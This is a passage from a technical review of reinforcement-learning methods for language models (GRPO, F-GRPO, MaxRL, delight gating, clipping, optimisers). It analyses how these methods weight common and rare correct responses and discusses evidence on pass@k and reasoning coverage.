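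Groups of eight give different weights from very large ones. The table shows the weight on ∇p for N = 8, obtained by averaging over the possible numbers of successes:

| Success rate | Expected return | GRPO | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 | MaxRL with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

At p = 0.01, GRPO's weight is 2.6, well below the 10 given by the large-group formula. F-GRPO gives hard prompts a larger share of the update by cutting the weight of easy prompts by more than half, without increasing the weight at p = 0.01.

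Plyusov and colleagues added the focal weight to GRPO and to two of its variants, DAPO and CISPO, which limit the size of updates differently. They trained three language models with groups of eight. The table shows the average change on six mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points of pass@256:

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.2 | +3.2 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +4.9 | +0.3 | +3.9 |
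| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +3.5 | +8.1 | +1.7 |

Average pass@1 in mathematics stayed the same or rose in all nine cases, by at most 2.8 points. On benchmarks outside mathematics, pass@256 rose by 4.1 points on average.

The focal weight never exceeds 1, so it also makes updates smaller overall. The earlier control run matched the average reduction by using a lower learning rate. In mathematics, it reached a pass@256 of 69.2%, against 70.3% for F-GRPO, so smaller updates can account for most of the gain there. They explain much less outside mathematics, where the lower learning rate raised pass@256 from 55.9% to 57.9% and F-GRPO raised it to 63.3%. In mathematics, plain GRPO with a KL penalty had a higher pass@256 than F-GRPO, at 72.0%, but a lower pass@1 (37.2% against 38.6%).

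The mazes with a single accepted solution give cleaner evidence that the balance between prompts matters, because the model has no alternative solutions to lose. Depending on group size, final pass@256 was between 67.3% and 76.9% with GRPO and between 75.9% and 96.5% with F-GRPO. Pass@1 also improved at every group size.

Decugis and colleagues varied how strongly training favours hard prompts by multiplying the advantage (reward minus group mean) by $(1-\hat p)^{\alpha-1}$. The size of a prompt's gradient is then proportional to $p(1-p)^{\alpha}$, which peaks at $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. Expected return corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, so its peak is at $p = 1/2$. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, pass@100 was highest for methods whose peak lay between 0.25 and 0.4.

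On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the fraction of unsolved tasks fell roughly as $k^{-b}$ with the number of attempts k. A larger b means that extra attempts help more. The starting model had b = 0.39. Training with Dr. GRPO, which targets expected return, lowered it to 0.34, while MaxRL ended at 0.37 and α = 2 at 0.39. Dr. GRPO lowered b because it stretched the differences between individual prompts' log-odds by a factor of 1.23, close to the 1.19 that Decugis and colleagues predicted from its weight function and the prompts' current success rates.

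They also found that a fixed emphasis on hard prompts makes each update noisier as training proceeds, because the prompts that remain unsolved are increasingly ones with faulty checks or ones beyond the model's ability. Their method, FADE, therefore gives the most weight to prompts whose success rate matches the current average, which rises during training. It also gives failures extra weight when the policy's entropy falls too low. On LiveCodeBench, FADE beat the best fixed weights at every k they measured.

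### The balance among correct responses stays the same

MaxRL and the focal weight both multiply a whole prompt's gradient by one number, so every correct response in a group, common or rare, still has the same advantage. With exact gradients and a single prompt, the weight changes only how fast the policy moves along its path. In the earlier example with correct responses A and B, A was 52 times as common as B when the failure rate reached about 0.10. MaxRL would reach that failure rate sooner, but A would still be 52 times as common as B.

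Rare correct responses lost less probability under F-GRPO than under GRPO. Their negative log-likelihood rose by 0.46 during training instead of 0.68, and a language model judge rated the solution strategies as more varied. This is probably because the policy moved less far in the same direction on easy prompts. To change the balance between frequent and rare responses, a method has to treat individual responses differently, as rewards for rarity do.

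### The delight gate

Osband's method, the Delightful Policy Gradient, takes the probability of each sampled action into account. It multiplies the action's contribution to the gradient by

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-A\ell/\eta}}, \qquad \ell = -\log\pi(a),$$

where A is the advantage, ℓ is the action's surprisal and η is a temperature, which all the experiments set to 1. Osband calls the product Aℓ "delight". A rare success has a gate close to 1, a rare failure has one close to 0, and for very common actions the gate is about one half.

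To see how this shifts weight between prompts, take a baseline of zero and a single correct answer with probability p. Failures then have no advantage and contribute nothing. A success has A = 1, so its gate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\log p}} = \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

The coefficient on ∇log p changes from p to p/(1 + p). The gate always lies between 1/2 and 1, so it can favour a hard prompt over an easy one by at most a factor of two. For prompts with success rates of 99% and 1%, the ratio of the coefficients falls from 99 to about 50, whereas maximum likelihood would make them equal. Osband proves that the expected update moves closer to the maximum-likelihood direction, but in this setting the change is small.

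The baseline makes a large difference. Suppose a prompt has ten possible answers, the wrong ones are equally likely, and the baseline is the success rate. The gate then multiplies the prompt's whole gradient by about 0.98 at a success rate of 1%, 0.39 at 50% and 0.006 at 99%. The factor falls because, with this baseline, nearly all of a well-solved prompt's gradient comes from its rare failures, which the gate suppresses.

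Osband's main test turns MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into a reinforcement learning problem. The network guesses a digit and learns only whether the guess was right. Gating closed about half the gap in error between an ordinary policy gradient and supervised training.

Lower noise was only part of the reason the gated method did better. Osband also trained a network on the exact policy gradient, computed from the true labels, and took its error as the lowest that sampling could achieve. The gated method got below this error with all four baselines tested, including zero, so even the modest rebalancing with a zero baseline helped. With the success rate as baseline, the gated method needed only one sample per image to match the exact gradient's error.

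The gate also did better than REINFORCE and the widely used PPO at training a small transformer to reverse sequences, and its lead grew with sequence length. That transformer had only two layers. In large language models, unlike on MNIST, every complete correct response is so improbable that a gate based on its probability would be almost exactly 1, on easy and hard prompts alike. Applying the gate to each token avoids this, but the gate then depends on how surprising each token is, and the calculation for whole prompts no longer applies.

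### Escaping a corner, and a counterexample

The gate also affects the corner trap, in which a policy settles on a second-best option because the worst option keeps the average reward low. Mei and Osband analyse the zero-temperature limit, where the gate removes every action with a negative advantage.

If the three options with rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 have probabilities 0.005, 0.985 and 0.01, the ordinary gradient raises the second-best option's logit at a rate of 0.0074 and the best option's at 0.0005. Without the contribution from draws of the worst option, the best option's logit still rises at about 0.0005, but the second-best option's falls at about 0.0004.

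Their theorem covers starting points near a corner where the best option has at least a fraction 1/K of the probability outside the favourite, with K the number of options. The policy then either leaves the neighbourhood of the corner or makes the best option as probable as the favourite within a time of

$$\frac{4K}{\Delta\,\varepsilon_0}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(\text{favourite})}{\pi_0(\text{best})},$$

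where Δ is the difference in reward between the two and $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial probability of everything except the favourite. Mei and Osband describe this bound as logarithmic in the ratio of the initial probabilities. But $\varepsilon_0$ is in the denominator, so a policy that starts ten times closer to the corner has a bound more than ten times as long. The real improvement is that the best option gains on the favourite from the start. In simulations at temperature 1, the escape time grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ, while for the ordinary gradient it grew faster than that.

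The proof assumes that every situation has its own logits, and Mei and Osband give an example where it fails because situations share parameters. An agent faces one of two situations with equal probability, and a single parameter sets the probability p of taking a certain action in both. The action earns 10 in the first situation and −100 in the second, and declining it earns 0. The expected reward is −45p, so the agent should never take the action, and the ordinary gradient drives p to zero.

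At zero temperature, the gate discards the draws that earned −100, because their advantage is negative. The second situation still gives credit for declining the action, but this credit shrinks as p falls, and the update becomes

$$5\,p(1-p)(1-11p).$$

Training therefore stops at p = 1/11, with an expected reward of about −4.1. At temperature 1, it stops near p = 0.116, with an expected reward of about −5.2.

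The failure can occur only when the same action is good in one situation and very bad in another, and the two situations share parameters. It did not appear when Mei and Osband trained an MNIST network to give one wrong digit for every image and then retrained it with reinforcement learning. After 10,000 steps of retraining, the gated method had about the same error whether the bad training had lasted one step or 10,000, while the ordinary policy gradient's error rose steadily with the length of the bad training.

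## Tokens, shared parameters and clipping in language models

A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, although the calculations so far assume that it can draw the same response repeatedly. The earlier example of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, had a total probability of about 10⁻²³, so a group of eight responses almost always contains eight different texts. "Frequent" therefore has to describe a class of responses, and whether training favours frequent responses depends on which class we choose.

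### What counts as the same response

If we classify responses by final answer, a problem with one correct answer has only one correct class, so no rare correct answer can lose out to a common one. If we classify them by strategy, such as induction or telescoping, a rare strategy can lose out, but someone has to decide which responses use the same strategy.

*ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this decision by estimating a response's frequency as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For the 500-token response, the estimate is 0.9, which implies 7.2 expected copies in a group of eight. The true expected number is about 10⁻²². The estimate ranks responses by how predictable their wording is, which may be only weakly related to how common their strategy is.

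The choice of class can reverse the prediction. In the earlier example, correct responses A and B had probabilities 0.20 and 0.02 and an advantage of 0.78. Suppose A is a strategy with a thousand equally likely wordings, while the model always words B the same way. If every wording has its own logit, each wording of A has a logit rate of 0.0002 × 0.78, or about 0.00016, against 0.0156 for B, so B gains on A. If each strategy has a single logit, A's rises ten times as fast as B's. Language models are probably closer to the single-logit case, because reinforcing one wording usually makes similar wordings more likely.

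### How one update moves other responses

A network computes all its logits from the same parameters. With exact gradients and small steps, the logit of response j changes at the rate

$$\dot z_j = \sum_i K_{ji}\,p_iA_i,$$

where $K_{ji}$ is the dot product of the gradients of the two logits with respect to the parameters. Separate logits correspond to $K_{ji}=1$ for i = j and 0 otherwise, which gives back the earlier rate $p_jA_j$. A thousand wordings whose gradients are identical behave like one option with their combined probability.

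Partial overlap can help or hurt a rare response. In the example with a single wrong response of probability 0.78, the logit rates are:

| Overlap | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.156 | 0.016 |
| K = 0.5 between A and B | 0.164 | 0.094 |
| K = 0.5 between B and the wrong response | 0.156 | −0.070 |

In the second row, every update on A also helps B, just as updates on a common proof might help a rare one that uses the same algebra. In the third row, B's logit falls even though B is correct, because B resembles the failures. Updates on one prompt can likewise help or hurt responses to another, which is why training on some problems improved performance on others in the software engineering runs but temporarily reduced pass@k in the mazes.

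Fan and colleagues use the term "semantic coupling" for the spread of collapse from one prompt to related prompts. Their theorem compares two responses to a related prompt: one that appeared in the training group for the original prompt and one that did not. Let λ be the overlap of a response's gradient with itself and ρ its overlap with other responses' gradients. For a response drawn once in a group of N, the ratio of its guaranteed logit increase to the largest possible increase for the undrawn one is

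$$R = \frac{y}{S}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\rho}+N-1\right)-1,$$

where y is the logit change that the training group calls for in that response and S is the sum of these changes over the group. The drawn response is certain to gain more when R exceeds 1. This is a demanding condition. If eight different responses have equal shares of the update, R is (λ/ρ − 1)/8, so λ/ρ would have to exceed 9.

To test the idea, Fan and colleagues tracked the probability that their classifier, trained only on Persian cats, would label held-out Siamese cats "Siamese". This probability fell, and it fell faster when groups were larger and when the Siamese inputs were more similar to the Persian ones.

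The effect of similarity contradicts the theorem. A larger λ/ρ should make the collapse spread more, but the paper's appendix gives it as 1.38 for the most similar inputs and 1.72 for the least similar, whereas according to the main text the ratio increases with similarity. The test also doesn't isolate the loss of a correct answer that was never drawn. "Siamese" earned no reward on Persian inputs, so training penalised that label directly and the penalty carried over to similar inputs, as in the third row of the table.

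### Rare tokens have large gradients

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that low-probability tokens influence training too much, while *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that they receive weaker updates than common tokens. Both claims can be right because they describe different quantities.

As with whole responses, the score of a token with probability π raises that token's logit by 1 − π and lowers the other logits by the same total, so the gradient from one draw is roughly proportional to 1 − π. Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form for every layer of a network. The bounds can be far apart in a deep network, but the gradient sizes the team measured followed the same pattern.

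To get the average contribution of a token's draws, we have to multiply by how often the model draws it:

| Token probability π | Size per draw, 1 − π | Average size, π(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

One draw of the rarest token has 99 times the effect of one draw of the most common token, but their average contributions are equal. The token with probability 0.5 contributes about 25 times as much as either. Draws of other tokens also move a token's logit. Including them, the logit's expected rate of change is the token's probability times its advantage at that position, multiplied by the chance that the model reaches the position. A rare strategy thus gets few updates to both its first token and the steps that follow.

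Rare tokens can still dominate as a group. If one token has probability 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the fifty contribute 0.495 in total and the common one 0.25. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* that low-probability tokens made up most of the gradient magnitude in a training step, even after accounting for how rarely the model samples them. But that total combines many different tokens and counts rewards and penalties alike.

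To test the influence of rare tokens, Yang and colleagues sorted the tokens from GRPO training on logic puzzles into four groups by probability, then updated the model on one group at a time. Updating only on tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of all four groups in nearly the same way as a full update. It also changed tokens above 0.75 more than updating on those tokens alone did. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became more probable. Because all tokens share the same parameters, the large gradients from rare tokens can outweigh the small gradients from common ones.

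Updating on a sampled token also changes the probabilities of the alternatives at the same position. Suppose one token has probability 0.90 and ten others have 0.01 each. Reinforcing one of the rare tokens gives it a relative growth rate of 1.79, the other nine a rate of 0.79 and the dominant token a rate of −0.10. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that rewarding a rare token can broaden the distribution in this way. Penalising the rare token reverses every sign, so the other rare tokens lose probability and the dominant one gains. *SPS* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect. A failed response that used one rare token can therefore reduce the probability of a correct continuation that uses a different rare token at the same point.

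### Opposite remedies

Yang and colleagues proposed two methods. One gives rare tokens less weight by multiplying each token's advantage by απ + 1 − α, where π is the token's probability. The other updates on rare tokens first and common ones afterwards. On logic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model, the first method improved on plain GRPO by 36%, the second by 38%, and the two together by 46%. On mathematics the gains were about one percentage point or less. Removing the common tokens from training made results much worse.

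Huang, Meng and colleagues did the opposite and multiplied the advantage by 1 + α(1 − π), which gives rare tokens more weight. They compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with DAPO as the baseline. The table shows averages over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 42.1 | 57.9 |
| Less weight on rare tokens | 43.1 | 53.6 |
| More weight on rare tokens | 43.8 | 62.3 |

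Giving rare tokens more weight and giving them less weight both raised accuracy, but only more weight raised pass@16. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the version with less weight on rare tokens used a tighter clipping limit (the looser one made its training unstable). In a separate experiment, Huang, Meng and colleagues stopped the model from sampling the least likely tokens, which together held about 5% of the probability at each step, and performance dropped substantially.

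*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) attributes such disagreements to the number of updates per batch of samples. With two updates, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, rare tokens had the largest gradients. With sixteen updates, clipping removed many of the rare tokens' contributions, and common tokens dominated. On this account, reducing the weight of rare tokens should help with two updates and hurt with sixteen.

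The paper's own results support only part of this. Combined, Yang and colleagues' two methods did worse with sixteen updates than with two, as predicted. But even with two updates, they averaged 33.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 38.7% for DAPO. On questions about tables, they scored slightly higher than DAPO with the 7-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues had advised against combining the methods for mathematics, so the retest may understate how well each works alone.

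### What clipping removes

GRPO limits each batch's update by clipping, which comes from an earlier method, PPO. Clipping uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. A typical ε is 0.2.

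The same ratio can correspond to very different changes in probability. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, far above the upper limit of 1.2, though the token's probability has risen by only about 0.01. Another token can fall by 0.19, from 0.99 to 0.80, and stay within the limits. A rewarded token that starts above about 0.83 can never reach the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

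Rare tokens reach the clipping limits more often because their ratios vary more. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* derives a variance proportional to (1 − π)² for small steps and measures an exponent of about 1.9. Clipping normally has no effect on the first update, when every ratio is 1. But Qi and colleagues found that the sampling software and the training software can compute different probabilities from identical parameters. Ratios between these probabilities are especially volatile for rare tokens.

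The upper limit reduces diversity by restricting rewards for rare tokens, while the lower limit helps preserve it by restricting penalties that would push probability towards the dominant token. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same pattern for entropy. However, *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* reports that blocking penalties on rare tokens increases entropy until training collapses.

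Park and colleagues describe another feedback effect. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by the probability ratio, so a rewarded token that has become more likely since sampling also gets a larger gradient. Clipping limits this increase to 20% when ε = 0.2, and the ratio starts again from 1 with each new batch, so the effect is small compared with a tenfold difference in sampling frequency.

### More passes over the same batch

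Clipping can also help rare responses if the model trains on the same batch more than once. He and colleagues suggest that early updates push the common correct proofs past the upper limit, and later updates then act mainly on the rarer proofs still below it. This helps only the rare proofs in the batch.

That can be consistent with the finding that more updates reduce the influence of rare tokens, because a rare proof can consist mostly of common tokens, and He and colleagues used two or three passes, far fewer than sixteen updates. Making many updates also changes the direction of training. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* compared the clipped gradient with one that used all the samples in a single on-policy step. The two were similar in size but differed in direction by about 47 degrees.

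### Adam and momentum

Most language model training uses AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients get relatively larger steps. This should help B if each response has its own logit. With one sample per update in the example, this ratio is about 0.55 for A's logit and 0.14 for B's, so A's logit rises about 3.8 times as fast as B's, instead of ten times as fast.

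A language model has no separate parameter for each response, so Adam can't single out a rare response in this way. Fan and colleagues' classifier collapsed faster with AdamW than with plain gradient ascent. They attribute this to a larger effective learning rate, so the result doesn't show that AdamW divides the update less evenly.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared optimisers on language models and found that plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) performed about as well as AdamW. With Qwen3-8B and responses of up to 8,000 tokens, SGD averaged 70.0% over six benchmarks and AdamW averaged 69.5%. Successive gradients also pointed in almost unrelated directions, so momentum had little to accumulate. The rapid collapse that momentum caused in the classifier, which received the same kind of input at every step, is therefore less likely in a language model. The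 study did not track rare correct responses, so its results can't rule out an effect of AdamW on them.

### Is GRPO's objective to blame?

He et al. defend GRPO's objective on the grounds that it depends on the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, and a rare response needs a smaller increase in probability to reach a given ratio. If training fully maximised the objective on each batch, every correct response in the batch would end up near 1 + ε times its old probability. With ε = 0.2, A would rise from 0.20 to 0.24 and B from 0.02 to 0.024, so A would still be ten times as common as B.

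But training usually takes only one step per batch, and for that step GRPO's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with rescaled advantages. The step is limited by how far the parameters move, so it doesn't matter that B needs a smaller increase in probability. Relative to all other responses, B's logit would have to rise nearly as far as A's, by about 0.19 compared with 0.23. But the model draws A ten times as often, so with separate logits the expected step still raises A's logit ten times as fast, even without Adam or momentum.

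Still, sampling frequency alone can't explain the rank bias that He and colleagues found. They examined correct proofs that the model had already sampled, and long proofs rarely repeat. If each text had its own logit, a typical proof and an unusual one that each appeared once would get the same logit increase. Shared parameters probably explain the difference. A typical proof resembles many other rewarded proofs, so their updates also raise its probability, whereas an unusual proof gets little increase beyond that from its own update. He and colleagues also measured the probabilities after the model had trained on thousands of other problems, so these indirect effects had time to build up.

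He and colleagues reproduced the bias in a small environment where a two-layer network chose among 128 actions, several of which could be correct. The network can draw the same action repeatedly, so the ordinary policy gradient is enough to favour the common ones. They suspect that the optimiser is responsible, but did not test this by comparing optimisers in either setting. They are right that the objective would allow rare and common responses to grow at the same relative rate, but in practice sampling, the softmax and shared parameters lead gradient ascent to favour the common ones.

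## What has been measured in trained language models

Formal proof provides the most direct test of whether training favours common responses. Lean checks every step of a proof, so a correct response cannot be a lucky guess.

### Rank bias in theorem proving

He and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that could already prove many theorems, and trained it with GRPO on 9,600 problems. Nearly all the problems came from a collection for which an earlier, compute-intensive search had found proofs. The model attempted 32 proofs per problem and trained on each problem once.

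For the first 800 problems, the team computed the probability of every sampled proof under the model before and after training. They ranked each problem's 32 samples from most to least probable under the original model. The uplift rate for a rank is the fraction of correct proofs at that rank whose probability rose after training. This rate was clearly higher for proofs that were already probable, and close to zero for the rarest ones. It doesn't measure how much each probability rose, because the ratios of new to old probability varied too much to average.

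The ranking uses the probability of the whole text, which tends to be lower for longer proofs. It therefore sorts proofs partly by length, so a bias against long proofs would look much like a bias against improbable ones.

He and colleagues also measured pass@k on 200 theorems held out of training. GRPO substantially raised pass@k for k from 1 to 16. The gain shrank as k increased further, and at large k, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

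### Why pass@k depends on success rates near 1/k

He and colleagues explain the link between the two results by supposing that training multiplies a problem's success rate p by 1.2, the upper clipping limit. The table shows how many percentage points this adds to pass@k:

| Original success rate | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/8 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/128 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
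| 1/512 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

Raising a problem's success rate p by a small fraction ε of itself adds about $\varepsilon\,kp(1-p)^{k-1}$ to pass@k, which is largest when p is 1/k. When p is much higher, k samples almost always include a success already, and when p is much lower, they almost never do, even after the increase. Improving pass@512 therefore requires raising success rates of around one in 512.

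This explains why pass@512 might not improve, but it can fall only if the success rate drops on some problems. The uplift rates can't show that this happened. A problem with a success rate of 1/512 yields a correct proof in only 6% of groups of 32, so most of the correct proofs in the ranking came from easier problems. The model can stop producing a rare proof of an easy problem without any effect on pass@512.

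Rank bias can persist even when pass@k does not fall. In a control run, He and colleagues raised the KL penalty from 0.02 to 0.10. Pass@k at large k then no longer fell below the original model's, but the rarest proofs still seldom gained probability.

Their small environment with 128 actions suggests how the two can be connected. Training rewarded every action whose score reached 1, and by that standard pass@k rose for every k up to 32. But when only actions with a score of at least 4 or 5 counted as correct, pass@32 fell during training. Nothing in the reward favoured keeping the few actions that also met the stricter standard. Similarly, a language model could lose a method that its training problems don't require but harder ones do.

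The fall in pass@k at large k may also depend on the training run. DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version of the same prover had a higher pass@128 than the starting model on the 200 theorems (87.5% against 83.1%) and on the standard miniF2F test (51.2% against 49.2%).

### The original model catches up

The wider debate began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which found that trained models solved more problems than their originals with few samples per problem, but fewer with hundreds. Each original model also solved nearly every problem that its trained version solved. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 samples per problem, there were only 0–1% of problems that the trained model solved and the original did not.

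Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. REINFORCE and GRPO both raised pass@1 on all four test sets, but pass@256 fell. The table shows the result for REINFORCE:

| Test set | Original pass@1 (%) | Original pass@256 (%) | Pass@256 after training (%) |
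|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 | 96.2 | 92.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 78.5 | 68.7 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

Much of the drop in pass@256 came after pass@1 had nearly stopped improving. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The team also tracked individual problems. Some that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, mostly early in training, but more went from solvable to unsolved, and these losses accumulated. Chance accounts for some changes in both directions, since a problem with a constant success rate of 0.002 goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, but it would not produce a growing excess of losses.

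In a further experiment, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems with a particular number of successes in the group. Updating only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's on two harder benchmarks, while updating on problems with more successes could lower it. They conclude that training on problems the model already solves causes the decline.

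That is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the choice of problems. With rewards of 1 and −1 and no baseline, a group of eight failures only moves probability away from the sampled failures, while a group of eight successes only reinforces the sampled successes. GRPO would assign zero advantage to every response in both groups. The gain from all-failure groups may therefore come from spreading probability more widely, not from learning anything specific about hard problems.

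These comparisons are less reliable on small benchmarks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and training problems as Chen, Zheng and colleagues, and reported that GRPO left pass@256 on AIME 2025 unchanged at 46.7%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that GRPO lowered it from 53.3% to 46.7%. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the two scores for the original model differ by two problems, as much as the drop that Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured after training.

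### Token limits, templates and lucky answers

Training can also raise a score by changing how a model writes. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the models they started from. All the starting models already reasoned at length before answering. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- Finishing is the part due to answering before the token limit.
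- Reliability is the part due to being right more often once an answer is finished.
- Reach comes from problems on which the original model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same count with the models swapped.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. Where the original model had enough room to finish, the gain came mostly from solving problems more reliably. Solving problems beyond the original model's reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In one batch of 121, the original model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

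Subtracting the reverse cases matters because eight attempts can easily miss a rare success. At a limit of 16,000 tokens, there were 128 cases in which only the trained model succeeded and 153 in which only the original did. Without the subtraction, the 128 would have looked like new abilities. But eight attempts per problem are too few to show whether successes with probabilities near 1/256 survive training.

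The prompt template can create an apparent gain in coverage too. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained Qwen3-0.6B with a template that suppressed its usual reasoning. They then tested it on 250 harder mathematics problems, with that template and with one that allowed reasoning and a higher token limit:

| Template | Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning suppressed | Original | 25.8 | 89.6 |
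| Reasoning suppressed | After 100 steps | 62.9 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning allowed | Original | 61.4 | 92.8 |
| Reasoning allowed | After 100 steps | 68.6 | 93.2 |

With reasoning suppressed, training seems to add 3.2 points to pass@256, but switching the original model to the other template adds the same 3.2 points. With reasoning allowed, the difference shrinks to 0.4 points. Training didn't lower pass@k at large k either, although this was one small model after a short training run.

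A large k also gives a model many chances to reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Lin and colleagues examined 50 problems that the original model had failed in 64 attempts with reasoning suppressed. In 192 further attempts, it gave the right answer at least once on 48% of the problems, but a language model judge found a valid derivation on only 16%. When a benchmark checks only final answers, part of an original model's lead at large k may therefore be luck. Such luck can't explain the decline in Lean, where the checker rejects faulty proofs.

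### Problems the original model did not solve

In some experiments, training clearly extended what a model could solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to write formal specifications for programs. With up to 256 samples per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems, while the supervised model it started from solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 88.2% with only eight samples. With 256, it solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

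*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used controlled problems that required shortcuts. After training, the model reliably solved the hardest ones within 16 attempts, while the original model almost never produced a complete solution even with 1,024. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a smaller example from AIME 2025, where the MaxRL model solved three problems that neither the original model nor the GRPO model solved. Both of those models assigned very low probability to the MaxRL model's correct responses.

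Other evidence for new abilities is weaker because k is too small. *KARL* (2026) trained a search agent whose best result in two attempts beat the original model's best in 16. Raising a success rate from 0.1 to 0.6 would be enough to do this, because the new pass@2 would be 0.84 and the original pass@16 would be 0.81. The agent also solved some prompts that the original had never solved and that were excluded from the training set, which is stronger evidence. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on pretraining checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32, but the original models in Yue and colleagues' study overtook the trained ones only at much larger k. In tests of factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models led up to k = 64, but that the gap narrowed substantially towards k = 256.

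*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for how training on rewarded samples can produce solutions that the original model almost never wrote. It starts from the fact that the probability of completing a chain of steps is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It then succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and pass@256 is about 22%. If training on easier problems raises each step's success rate to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 35% of the time and pass@256 is practically 100%.

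The model could already do every step in this example, yet training made a problem it could almost never solve easy. Whether that counts as a new ability or as sharpening depends partly on how those terms are defined. The result is also compatible with frequency weighting, because the model can get better at its usual method while a rarer method for the same problem disappears.

### Does coverage shrink first and expand later?

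One response to Yue and colleagues is that most training runs stop too early. ProRL reports that the set of solvable problems kept growing when training ran much longer than usual on several kinds of task. Yao and colleagues propose two stages of training to reconcile the findings. At first, training reinforces common responses with a positive advantage and hardly changes the rare ones. Once the common responses have nearly all the probability, a better but rarer response can begin to take over.

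Their demonstration uses a three-option bandit in which the rare option earns more than the common one. It is an example of the escape from a suboptimal corner described earlier, in which the common option eventually has a negative advantage. With verifiable rewards, a common correct response and a rare one both earn 1, so the common one never has a negative advantage and the second stage of the escape doesn't begin.

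Yao and colleagues recognise that real rewards are 0 or 1, but argue that importance weights can still make some correct responses count more than others. These weights return to 1 with each new batch, so the difference can't last. Their account applies better to choosing between methods with different success rates.

Their language model experiments don't show a second stage under standard GRPO. The policy's entropy on test problems fell sharply and recovered only under GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of tokens, and under variants that trained only on responses with negative advantages. Chen, Zheng and colleagues saw almost the reverse order, with most newly solved problems appearing early and the losses building up later.

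In Yang's comparison, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics at its training limit of about 8,000 tokens came from finishing more often. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps had a correlation of only 0.13 with a stricter version of reach. This is weak evidence against the benefits of long training, because the models also differed in data and algorithm. ProRL's results don't isolate the effect of duration either, because it periodically resets the reference policy and the optimiser.

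### Which answers gain probability

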